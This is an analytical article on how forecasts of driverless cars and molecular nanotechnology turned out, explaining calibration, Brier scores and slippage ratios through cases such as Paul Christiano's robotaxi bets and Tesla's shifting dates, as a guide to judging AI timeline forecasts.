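# How forecasts of driverless cars and nanotechnology turned out, and what they teach about forecasting AI

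## The two technologies and what calibration means

From the 1980s to the late 2010s, engineers, company heads and futurists predicted when two technologies would arrive: driverless cars, which carry passengers with no human driver on board, and molecular manufacturing, the building of objects by placing molecules one at a time with programmable machines. Most of the predicted dates have passed, and comparing them with what happened can help people judge today's forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as cheap copies of human experts would. Nobody can check the dates in those forecasts yet.

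Old forecasts about these technologies are harder to interpret than they look, mostly because "self-driving" and "nanotechnology" both came to include things far easier to build than what the boldest forecasters had in mind. A prediction can be true or false depending on which meaning the reader uses.

### Driverless cars

The usual vocabulary for driverless cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by SAE International, an association of aerospace and vehicle engineers. It defines six levels of automation, based on whether the person or the system does each part of the driving: steering and controlling the speed, watching the road and reacting to it, and coping when equipment fails or conditions turn bad (the "fallback").

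| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and reacting | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | No automation |
| 1 | Human and system share | Human | Human | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Human | Human | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Human on standby | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a human could drive |

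At level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the human is still the driver and must watch the road constantly, ready to step in as soon as the software misses something. At level 4 the human no longer has that duty. If a computer fails or the car reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle, the system must bring the car to a safe stop by itself, even if the person in the driver's seat is asleep. A level 5 car isn't restricted to particular conditions. It could drive anywhere in its region, in any weather, that a typically skilled human could manage, though a flooded road might still stop it, as it would a person.

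The limit on conditions is called the "operational design domain", or operating domain for short. It covers the places, weather, road types and times of day for which the makers designed the car. One of SAE International's examples is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day, on a fixed set of roads. The domain matters at least as much as the level when scoring forecasts. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, so "level 4 by 2020" means very little unless the forecaster says where the cars will drive.

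The level can also mislead because it reflects what the manufacturer intends, and no test exists to determine it. Under the standard, a prototype designed for level 4 counts as level 4 even while an employee sits behind the wheel ready to take over. A company could therefore truthfully announce a level 4 car years before a member of the public could ride in one alone. The presence of a human driver is a cruder measure, but outsiders can check it.

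SAE International advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for a car with no driver present, a car that no person is driving, and a car whose software does any part of the driving. In Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype*, the transport engineer Steven Shladover also criticizes how the term is used, pointing out that a product sold as "full self-driving" needs constant human supervision. SAE's levels of driving automation date only from January 2014, so earlier forecasters had no agreed terms.

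A driverless car may still get help from people in a control centre, who advise it when it sends a request. This is called remote assistance. In a typical case, the car stops for a large object in its lane, and an assistant looks through the cameras, sees that it is an empty bag, and tells the system to go ahead. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's car project, gives another example in *Fleet response* (2024), where the software meets an odd arrangement of cones at a construction site and sends a human agent a question about which lane they close. The software keeps driving throughout and can reject the advice. If a distant person does the steering and braking, SAE International's standard calls it remote driving and does not count it as automation. These distinctions are also recent, as *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists the terms for remote support among the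 main changes in that year's revision.

It is hard to establish how much the cars rely on this help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars driving over four million miles a week. That is too few people to be secretly driving the fleet, since 70 people steering round the clock at 20 miles an hour would cover only about 235,000 miles a week. But the staffing figure doesn't show how often the cars need advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that his staff asked seven companies how often they do, and all seven refused to answer. Tesla did tell the senator that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, which counts as remote driving under the standard.

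The advice can also be wrong or useless. The same report cites federal investigators who found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, until a police officer got in and drove the car away. Such a car still counts as driverless because the software does the driving, but a forecast of cars that need no human help at all would be wrong.

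The wave of forecasts grew out of three races. In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered $1 million to the first team whose vehicle could drive itself across 142 miles of desert within ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished; the best covered 7.5 miles, according to DARPA (2014). In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's entry won $2 million by finishing in just under seven hours. In 2007 the agency moved the contest to a staged town in California, with traffic rules and other moving vehicles. Six of the 11 teams finished, and Carnegie Mellon University's team won.

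The vehicles behind those results had each completed only one course on one day, with no paying passengers. Even so, it was understandable to expect rapid progress from them. DARPA drew a similar conclusion, at least in hindsight. Its *Grand Challenge* credits the races with creating a mindset and a research community that a decade later would make fleets of autonomous cars "a near certainty".

Google started its own project in 2009. It drew on the rival race teams, with Sebastian Thrun from Stanford and Chris Urmson from Carnegie Mellon. When Google made the project public in October 2010, its cars had covered 140,000 miles on Californian roads, always with a backup driver at the wheel, as Associated Press' *Google tests cars that can steer without drivers* (2010) reported. Brad Templeton, who followed the field closely, wrote a blog post as the story broke, 4brad's *Google robocar breakthrough*.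 He called the level of driving remarkable and said it had come sooner than he and many others had predicted. The first visible forecasting error was therefore too much pessimism about what a prototype could do. Thrun was fairly cautious about deployment, which he put more than eight years away, according to Robohub's *Google’ self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010). But Shladover reports that at the peak of the excitement, in the mid-2010s, virtually every major car maker and technology company was predicting widespread deployment by 2020.

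### Molecular manufacturing and the two meanings of nanotechnology

Molecular manufacturing never had a public demonstration like the desert race for driverless cars. The idea came from K. Eric Drexler. As an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1970s, he began to think that engineers could adapt the molecular machinery of living cells to make nonliving products. He set out the idea in a technical paper in 1981 and a popular book, *Engines of Creation*, in 1986.

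The book centres on the assembler, a molecule-sized building machine. Keiper (2003) explains in *The Nanotechnology Revolution* that an assembler could "place atoms in almost any reasonable arrangement". It would hold a small reactive group of atoms against the workpiece at a chosen position and angle until the two bonded, then fetch the next group. One assembler would take far too long to make anything a person could use, so assemblers would first have to copy themselves. If their number doubled each round, one assembler would become about a million after twenty rounds. Drexler's showpiece was a rocket engine. Workers would fill a vat with assemblers, fuel and raw materials, add a "seed" that stored the plans, and have a finished engine in less than a day.

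Drexler later changed the design. According to the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded to promote the idea, he and others worked out that swarms of tiny self-copying machines were far from the most efficient way to build with atomic precision. He instead proposed a desktop factory the size of a microwave oven that would turn industrial chemicals into finished goods. A fair scorer should probably count building either version as a success.

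Drexler argued that molecular machines that build things are possible because cells already contain them, and his textbook *Nanosystems* (1992) added designs and physics calculations for artificial ones. Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist, disputed that these could ever work. Even if Drexler was right, showing that a technology is possible does not show when it will arrive. The Foresight Institute concedes this in its own summary of Drexler's ideas, writing that one can be confident that important technologies will approach the limits of physical law, but not about how, when or at what cost. In 2003, seventeen years after Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, even Keiper, who was sympathetic to him, wrote that nobody knew how to make an assembler.

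Meanwhile, the meaning of "nanotechnology" had changed. Norio Taniguchi of the Tokyo University of Science proposed the word in the 1970s for engineering with a precision of about one nanometre, a billionth of a metre. Drexler's book introduced it to the public and linked it to assemblers. Then chemists and materials scientists, who had new tools for making very small particles and thin coatings, used the word for their own work. By 2003 nanotechnology products included sunscreens, paints, stain-repellent clothing and tennis equipment, and an official of the National Science Foundation had told Congress that photography was a branch of nanotechnology. Drexler objected that if research on waterproof fabric coatings qualified, the term had "become almost meaningless".

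Public money also went to nanotechnology in the broad sense. The US nanotechnology bill that President George W. Bush signed "bore scant resemblance" to what Drexler had promoted, writes McCray (2013) in *The Once & Future Nano King*. Around the fiftieth anniversary of the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture, which many people treat as the field's beginning, Keiper noted in the *Wall Street Journal* that none of the federal research money had yet gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology (reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Recent commentary*). As a result, someone who predicted in 1990 that nanotechnology would be a large industry by 2010 can point to coatings and particles and claim to have been right, whatever they meant at the time.

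### Calibration, scores and reference classes

Even when the meanings are settled, a forecaster can be wrong in more than one way. A single miss proves little, because events given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance, about seven should happen. If the events are unrelated, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will, by luck, see five or fewer happen about 15% of the time. Three or fewer would happen only about 1% of the time, so a record that poor is decent evidence of overconfidence.

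The condition that the events are unrelated is hard to meet. Ten companies that each promise a driverless car by 2020 rely on much the same sensors, software and hopes, so if one is late, the others probably will be too. Ten such failures may provide little more information than one or two.

Calibration also misses something. A forecaster who says 70% about everything, in a field where 70% of things happen, has perfect calibration and gives no help in telling the likely events from the unlikely ones. The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, deals with this by scoring each forecast separately:

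Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Ten such forecasts average 0.21 if seven of the events happen. A second forecaster who gave 90% to those seven events and 10% to the other three would average 0.01. If only three of the ten events happen, the 70% forecasts average 0.37, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50% every time. A forecast of 100% for an event that never happens scores 1, the worst possible score.

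A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to judge how a new case is likely to go. A family planning a kitchen renovation can estimate the time for each job, or it can ask how long the neighbours' kitchens took. The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class, and they are often the better guide. But choosing a reference class is difficult. Driverless cars had prototypes on public roads when the boldest dates were predicted, while assemblers existed only as drawings and calculations. A forecaster who groups both as "hyped technologies" ignores a difference that might matter.

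The choice is harder still for transformative AI, because it is defined by its economic effects. A system could pass every exam that experts pass and still not qualify if firms could not or did not use it. Dates for the wide use of a technology arguably belong in a different class from dates for a technical feat.

The lesson from past forecasts of driverless cars and molecular manufacturing depends on whether their errors followed a pattern that someone could have corrected for. If nearly all the dates were too early, or nearly all too late, by a similar proportion, a reader could shift a new date by that proportion. If some events came early and others late with no visible pattern, the record would justify a wider range of dates around the same middle, but no shift. If the errors depended on something identifiable, such as who made the forecast or whether it concerned a prototype or a public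 service, the right correction would differ from one forecast to the next.

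## Collecting old predictions and making them fit to score

Finding a pattern in forecasters' errors requires a fair sample of predictions, all judged by the same rules, and such a sample is hard to put together. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead have been. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that makes such forecasts when choosing what to fund. He found a few systematic evaluations and commissioned another, whose researchers registered their plan in advance, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them. His reasons affect every step from choosing the predictions to interpreting the scores.

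### Choosing predictions before looking at outcomes

Most of the arguments about long-range forecasting that Muehlhauser had seen were anecdotal. People who think it can work cite a few old forecasts that look prescient, and skeptics cite a few that failed badly. These examples don't give a success rate, even if they are all accurate, because nobody counted the forecasts left out. Scorers can avoid this problem by writing the rule for inclusion before collecting any forecasts. For example, they might include every dated prediction about driverless cars that three named newspapers printed between 2010 and 2018, including the unremarkable ones.

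The source of the predictions matters just as much. Executives' promises are the easiest to find, because the press reports them, but their dates are probably too early on the whole. An executive who is raising money, hiring engineers or selling cars gains from an early date, and so may have an incentive to be inaccurate. The executive may also mean the date more as a target for the staff than as a prediction. A company that expected a twenty-year wait had little reason to announce it. Muehlhauser complains that the forecasters in most of the exercises he saw had weak incentives to be accurate, since nobody had a concrete plan to check their answers later.

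Surveys of experts put the same question to everyone on the same day, and they reach people who would never issue a press release. But someone has to decide who is an expert, and people who expect a technology to succeed are more likely to work on it and perhaps more likely to answer. With bets, both sides lose money if they are wrong, and they usually agree on terms beforehand. But bets exist only where two people disagree, and they probably attract the more opinionated. It is also hard to infer a bettor's forecast from the odds, because someone who bets on an event at even odds presumably thinks it has more than a 50% chance, which could be 51% or 95%.

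Lists of famous failures are the worst source of old predictions because their compilers chose predictions that had failed. Such lists can help explain how forecasts go wrong, but they can't show how often that happens.

A collection of old forecasts can look optimistic if it draws only on press releases and sceptical if it draws only on informal conversations. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked people in technology companies, universities and the driverless-car industry whether ten US cities would have robotaxis (driverless cars hired by the ride) by July 2023. Almost everyone thought a 50% chance was too high, and the three people who worked on driverless cars said it seemed crazy. Yet around the same time, as Steven Shladover recalls, the industry was promising widespread deployment by 2020. Christiano later concluded that the evidence for wild overoptimism came down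 to company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk's remarks, though his own sample was small and informal, and he described it seven years after the conversations.

Scoring only the forecasts that have fallen due creates a less obvious bias. Suppose that in 2016 five people predicted an event for 2020 and five predicted it for 2035, and that it will happen in 2030. A scorer who looks in 2026 only at forecasts whose dates have passed sees five, all too early, and concludes that the forecasters were optimists, although the other five predicted too late a date. To avoid this, the scorer should select forecasts by when people made them, and keep those that aren't yet due on the list as open cases.

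### Writing each prediction as a forecast

The next step is to rewrite each prediction as an event, a place, a date and a probability, with resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the forecast came true. Muehlhauser gives examples from the study he commissioned. One forecast from 1972 was that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would be 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast can be scored as wrong. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is harder to score because it didn't specify how accurate a reliable one must be. Another forecast from that year was that there would be a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet made that true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions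 of people.

Recent company statements are also hard to score. In Waymo's *Ready to Ride*, from February 2026, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said the company expected to be giving more than a million rides a week by the end of the year. The forecast has an event, a place (everywhere Waymo operates) and a date (31 December 2026), but no probability. A scorer would also have to decide whether one record week is enough and whether free rides count. Liedtke (2026), in *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*, described the goal as a million *paid* trips. Even so, this is a fairly good forecast by industry standards. On 8 July 2026 Waymo wrote that it expected to welcome the public in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa "soon". Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) followed in September, without Las Vegas, but "soon" sets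 no deadline, so the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong.

Dates need the same care. "By 2020" can mean before the year begins or before it ends, so a forecast made at the start of 2017 could cover three years or four.

If a forecaster gave no probability, the scorer should leave the probability blank. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters often don't state their confidence, or use words such as "possibly" and "likely", which people interpret very differently. Without a clear confidence level, a success rate is hard to interpret. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but overconfident if they claimed 90%. Researchers have proposed a way to infer probabilities from the wording, but Muehlhauser wanted more evidence that it works before relying on it.

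### Judging it under a strict and a loose reading

Even after careful rewriting, some doubt about a forecast's meaning usually remains. The scorer can therefore judge each forecast twice, using the most demanding and the most generous reasonable readings. If both readings give the same answer, the vagueness doesn't affect the score. Muehlhauser also accepts vague forecasts on this condition. If the answers differ, the scorer should report both, because choosing one after seeing the outcome would allow the scorer's opinion of the forecaster to influence the score.

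Even when a forecast's meaning is clear, it can be hard to establish what happened. To check a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have a million people by 2000, Muehlhauser's researchers had two sources, neither with a figure for that exact year, and they had to guess from the trend. Robotaxi forecasts can be hard to check too, even though the events are recent and the companies announce them. On 8 July 2026 Waymo described "over 10 cities" where anyone could download an app and hail a car, but its own dated notices show that it opened Dallas and Houston to everyone only in August. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that Waymo pulled all 3,791 of its cars from service in May and began to bring them back gradually over the summer. That is hard to reconcile with Waymo's statement on 24 June that its cars were driving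 more than four million miles a week. A scorer should rely on dated notices about single cities where they exist, and be wary of totals from any source.

### Computing the scores

A forecast with a probability gets a Brier score. A forecast with only a date gets a slippage ratio:

slippage ratio = time the event really took ÷ time forecast

The scorer divides the actual time to the event by the predicted time, counting both from the day of the forecast. If someone said in January 2016 that an event would happen in January 2020, and it happened in January 2024, the ratio is 8 ÷ 4 = 2. A ratio of 1 means the event happened exactly on time, and a ratio below 1 means it came early. The ratio puts forecasts of different lengths on one scale, and readers can use it to stretch a new forecast by the usual error. However, the same delay raises the ratio more for short forecasts than for long ones.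 A two-year delay gives a ratio of 3 for a one-year forecast and only 1.2 for a ten-year forecast.

It also treats the stated date as the forecaster's middle guess, with the event as likely to come before it as after. But some people give the earliest possible date, and others give a date by which they are nearly sure the event will have happened. These dates will produce misleading ratios, in opposite directions.

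If the event still hasn't happened, the true ratio is unknown but has a lower bound. By December 2026 nearly 11 years had passed since January 2016, so a four-year forecast from that month that is still unfulfilled has a ratio of at least 2.7, and the bound rises every month. Dropping such cases because they have no final number removes the worst misses and makes the forecasters look better than they were. The median can include them. If five forecasts have ratios of 0.9, 1.3, 1.6, at least 2.5 and at least 2.7, the median is 1.6 however long the last two take, while the average would keep changing. The average is also biased upward, because two forecasts that are wrong by a factor of two in opposite directions have ratios of 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25 rather than 1.

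Forecasts of the same event tend to fail together, so it is safest to take the median ratio for each event and count events rather than forecasts. A single event also can't show who forecasts best, because if it doesn't happen, the person who gave it the lowest probability gets the best score, however bad their reasons.

Some of the obstacles Muehlhauser found remain after this work. A good score may only mean that the questions were easy, as with a forecast that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. Checking this requires a baseline, such as a simple extension of the trend or a poll of educated people from the same time, and old forecasts rarely come with either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem in his study of political experts by giving every question a fixed set of answers, so he knew how often random guessing would succeed. But when he published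 the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and most of his reported results were for questions less than about five years ahead. For driverless cars, a crude baseline would be to predict each January that the service won't arrive that year. This would be right every year except the year it arrives, so it wouldn't help someone who wants to know when that will be.

Muehlhauser adds that even a clear difference in accuracy between two groups of forecasters doesn't reveal its cause, unless someone randomly assigned them to different methods. Old forecasts may also differ too much from the ones a reader cares about today, in their subject or in the training of the people who made them, and careful scoring can't fix that. This second problem is probably the most serious of his objections for anyone who wants to apply the record of cars to AI.

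### Christiano's bets on ten cities

In early 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that driverless ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Because everyone disagreed with him, he went on to make a dozen similar bets. In April 2016 he gave the event a 60% probability. His forecast is unusually complete because it includes an event, a place, a date and a probability. He lowered his estimate to 50 to 60% by mid-2017 and to less than 50% by 2018. A scorer has to decide beforehand which estimate to use, since Christiano could draw on later news for the later ones. The April 2016 estimate is the natural choice because it is closest in time to the bets.

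In July 2023 Christiano conceded that he had lost. He thought Phoenix was the first city that might have met the bar, in 2022. One reader pointed out that the robotaxi company Cruise was carrying passengers from a waiting list in several cities and had announced others, and another asked whether the eight cities under discussion should count. A third objected that the San Francisco waiting list was fairly exclusive and that many of Cruise's users there could ride only between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., in half the city. The forecast required ten cities, so it failed even if all eight counted.

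Looking back, Christiano thought 30 to 40% would have been the right probability given the evidence available in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. The Brier scores below use 35%, the middle of his range.

| Probability given | Score, as it turned out | Score if ten cities had made it | Average score if the true chance was 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
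| 35% | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.29 |

His 60% scored worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by saying 50%, and the 10% forecast scored by far the best. His remark that 10% would have been just as unreasonable could still be right. As the last column shows, if the true chance was 35%, forecasts of 60% and 10% would do equally badly on average over many such questions, because both are 25 points off. But Christiano arrived at the 35% after he had seen the outcome. A sceptic who said 10% in 2016 could reply that the outcome is just what they expected, and one event can't show whether 35% or 10% was the better estimate.

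The dozen lost bets don't help to decide it either, because they were on much the same event and so provide little more evidence than one bet would. At even odds, someone who believes the chance is 60% expects to gain 20% of the stake. Christiano's later estimate was 35%, which implies an expected loss of 30% of the stake on each bet. His reasons for the change included that he had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject, that ten cities is a lot, and that experts know about obstacles they can't easily put into words.

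He does better on the slippage ratio than on the Brier score. On 24 February 2026, as Liedtke reported, Waymo expanded from six metropolitan areas to ten by adding Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando to Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta and Austin. That was 118 months after April 2016, compared with 87 months from April 2016 to July 2023, so the ratio is about 1.4. This probably understates the error a little, because someone who gives an event a 60% chance by July 2023 must have a somewhat earlier median estimate, and using that earlier date would raise the ratio.

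### His second forecast, and which cities count

In 2023, a reader asked Christiano whether he would take the bet again at even odds for July 2028, and he said yes. He added that his median was about 2.5 years until a member of the public could hail a driverless car in 10 of the 50 largest US cities. He had first written two years but changed it within a minute of posting, and he cited the change as a sign of how unstable the number was. Counting from the end of July 2023, his median date was the end of January 2026.

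Waymo announced its tenth metropolitan area less than four weeks later. The forecast was almost perfect if Orlando, one of the ten, counts among the 50 largest cities. By metropolitan area it does, ranking 21st in the country with nearly three million people. But Orlando isn't in Infoplease's *Top 50 Cities in the U.S. by Population & Rank*, which ends with Arlington, Texas, at 399,825 people. Lists like this count only people who live inside the city limits. The choice can make a large difference, as Miami ranks ninth by metropolitan area but 42nd by city. Christiano wrote "cities", so on the ordinary reading Waymo had reached nine in February. Nashville, which is well within the 50 largest, became the tenth when Waymo took its first public riders there on 7 April 2026, according to Panzer (2026), *Waymo Starts Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service in Nashville*.

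It is also debatable whether those riders were "the public". In the four cities added in February, Waymo sent invitations to "select riders" from the tens of thousands who had downloaded its app, and it also invited people in Nashville on a rolling basis (Waymo, 2026). A judge could count invited strangers as members of the public, or could decide that a service most people can't yet use isn't open to the public. The stricter reading is probably closer to what Christiano meant, because in July 2023 he described Waymo as "close to offering public rides" in San Francisco, when people on waiting lists were already riding there.

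The strict reading depends on when each city opened to anyone. Waymo announced this for San Francisco in June 2024 (Waymo, 2024) and for Los Angeles that November. Miami and Orlando followed on 15 April 2026, according to ClickOrlando's *Waymo expands driverless ride-hailing to all Orlando riders* (2026). Waymo then opened Nashville on 25 June, Dallas on 4 August and Houston on 20 August. It added San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October, according to its *From the road* (2026). The other cities are Phoenix and, if one counts places where passengers have to order the cars through Uber, Austin and Atlanta.

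| What counts | City that made ten | Date | Years taken | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any metropolitan area, invited riders | Four opened together | 24 February 2026 | 2.6 | 1.03 |
| 50 largest cities, invited riders | Nashville | 7 April 2026 | 2.7 | 1.07 |
| Any city, open to anyone | Houston | 20 August 2026 | 3.1 | 1.22 |
| 50 largest cities, open to anyone | San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa together | 14 October 2026 | 3.2 | 1.28 |

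The tenth city came after the median date in every row, by between 24 days and eight and a half months. An event has an even chance of coming after its median date, so this is hardly a failure. The bet for July 2028, which Christiano was also willing to make, would have won in every row with more than a year and a half to spare. But someone could make the second forecast look excellent or mediocre by choosing the row. The older forecast's ratio rises only from about 1.4 to 1.45 even in the strictest row, because a few months matter much less over seven years than over two and a half.

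Other rulings would shift the dates again. The table treats the Bay Area as one city, but Waymo also serves San José, as KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* describes, and San José is itself one of the 50 largest cities. Counting it separately would make the second row's date earlier, in February, and the fourth row's in August. Waymo suspended its San Antonio service in April, after floodwater swept away an empty car, and did not carry passengers there again until September, according to CultureMap San Antonio. A judge who required ten large cities to have working service for more than a few weeks at a time would make the date in Nashville's row later, in September. The roboticist Rodney Brooks disputes whether cars that get remote help should count as driverless.

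Some of the original bets set a harder condition, requiring the service to cover more than half of the commutes in each city. The bettors would calculate coverage by multiplying the share of days when the weather lets the cars run by the share of commutes that start and end inside the service area. Christiano's median for that version was 3.5 years, or the end of January 2027. The rule is exact but may be almost impossible to apply. In Nashville the first service area covered about 60 square miles, but a judge would also need to know where the city's commuters live and work and how often rain or ice stops the cars. Even the size of the service area can be unclear. ClickOrlando gives Orlando's as 60 square miles in the article but as a 60-mile radius in the line above it, which would be more than 11,000 square miles.

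## How forecasts of driverless cars turned out

Christiano's bets were about one event, the arrival of robotaxis in ten American cities, which did not happen until 2026. Other forecasters' predictions ranged from a first service in a small area to cars that could drive anywhere, and how accurate they were depends heavily on which of these the forecasters meant.

### Robotaxis at the end of 2026

Waymo now carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat in 14 American cities, counting the San Francisco Bay Area as one. It reached that number in September 2026, when it began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It is also expanding within cities, and in late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles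 of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

The best ride counts come from California, where Waymo reports them to a state regulator. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives 1,528,823 rides for September, or about 357,000 a week. That was Waymo's busiest month in the state, with 50% more rides than a year earlier. But July and August averaged only about 288,000 rides a week, fewer than June, and from July through September Waymo's cars drove nearly half their California miles without a passenger.

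It is too early to say whether Waymo will reach its target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026. If California supplied half of Waymo's rides in September 2026, the total was about 714,000 a week. But California had about 70% of the cars in August 2025, going by estimates in Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. If it supplied the same share of rides in September 2026, the total was about 510,000 a week. Even if the higher estimate is right, Waymo would need to grow by 40% in three months to reach its target.

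Tesla also runs robotaxis now. In November 2026, Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* listed service in eight cities in Texas and Florida, plus the Bay Area, where drivers still supervise the cars. Most of the cars are ordinary Model Ys. Austin and Dallas also have the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, which entered service in Austin in September. Tesla's service is still small. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* puts Tesla's unsupervised driving at one million miles and Waymo's lead at 200 million.

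In November Tesla began offering the Cybercab to selected private buyers at $29,990, plus $299 a month for the software, according to *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale* (Sinkewicz, 2026). On 3 December its chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that Tesla would sell "a few" that month and more in 2027. He also said that Tesla staff currently move stuck cars remotely and that the software to let owners do this isn't finished (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026).

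At the start of the year, Brooks ranked Amazon's Zoox a very distant second to Waymo and did not count Tesla's service as properly operational. Zoox was giving free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, in vehicles without driver controls. In China, Baidu said its Apollo Go service had passed 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

### What companies promised

*Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, by Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues, includes a long list of dates that companies gave for automated cars. They searched newspapers and press releases from January 2010 to September 2022 for dates from all the major companies working on these cars in the United States, but warn that the search was not exhaustive. They concluded that none of the earlier promises of commercial availability had come true by September 2022.

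Most of the promises in the table below come from their list, with updated outcomes. Lyft's comes from a September 2016 essay by its co-founder John Zimmer, and Waymo's from its March 2018 announcement of a deal with Jaguar. "Automated" here means level 4 or 5, with or without a safety driver (an employee who sits ready to take over).

| Company and year | Promise | Due | Kept on time? | December 2026 |
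|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | Automated cars commercially available | Before 2017 | No | Rides for hire, but no cars on sale |
| Google, 2014 | Automated cars "ubiquitous" | 2019 | No | Waymo in 14 cities |
| Ford, 2015 | Automated cars in limited areas, from any maker | 2020 | Arguable | Yes |
| Tesla, 2016 | Driverless cars commercially available | 2018 | No | On offer to selected buyers |
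| Nissan, 2016 | Driverless cars commercially available | 2025 | No | No |
| Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in automated cars | 2021 | No | No |
| General Motors (Cruise), 2017 | "Commercial launch at scale" in cities | 2019 | No | Cruise closed in 2024 |
| Ford, 2017 | Level 4 cars in production for ride-hailing | 2021 | No | Dropped in 2022 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million rides a day | 2022 | No | Aiming for a million a week |
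| Tesla, 2019 | Driverless taxi service run by Tesla owners | 2020 | No | Tesla runs its own taxis |

Several of these forecasts missed by a wide margin. In 2022, a year after most Lyft rides were supposed to be automated, a Lyft customer in Las Vegas could order an automated car, but it came with two safety drivers. In May 2025, Waymo had 1,500 Jaguars and was building about 2,000 more before a planned move to a different vehicle. Those would bring the total to about 3,500 of the 20,000 forecast, three years late.

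Ford's 2015 forecast is the exception, because whether it came true depends on how it is read. Mark Fields, then Ford's chief executive, expected automated cars in limited areas by 2020, not necessarily from Ford. In October 2020 Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the general public. Agrawal and colleagues mention that opening but still mark the forecast as unmet. They list it under private vehicles, and in that sense it was unmet, since nobody could buy such a car. It was correct if Waymo's service counts. Agrawal and colleagues also marked two promises for 2022 as unmet in September of that year, when three months remained.

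So "none of the dates was met" is a fair summary of the promises of mass deployment, but a little too negative about the narrower promises.

Waymo has done much better at keeping its more recent promises. Brooks, a critic of the industry's forecasts, credits it with a record of meeting them. It added Austin and Atlanta in 2025, as it had said it would. It then named five more cities for 2026 and was carrying passengers in all of them by the end of February. By then Waymo was repeating what it had already done elsewhere and forecasting only about a year ahead.

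### Musk's moving date

Tesla regularly pushed back its dates for driverless cars. In January 2016 Musk predicted that within two or three years a Tesla could drive from New York to Los Angeles with nobody in it. Later that year the company promised a coast-to-coast demonstration in 2017. The forecast in 2017 was that "true" autonomy was two years away. In 2019 it was that the software would be "feature-complete" by the end of the year, with driverless taxis in 2020. In 2021 level 5 autonomy was expected by the end of that year. Agrawal and colleagues list all of these predictions as unmet in September 2022.

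Musk's timelines got shorter, if anything, after his earlier forecasts failed, whereas a forecaster who learned from the misses would presumably have given longer ones. As a result, the slippage ratios are very large. No car could drive everywhere by December 2026, so the 2017 forecast has a ratio of at least 4.5, and the 2021 forecast is already above five. Short forecasts tend to have high ratios, but these were also nearly useless for planning, because a person who heard "next year" in 2016, 2019 and 2021 could not tell from that whether the true wait was two years or twenty.

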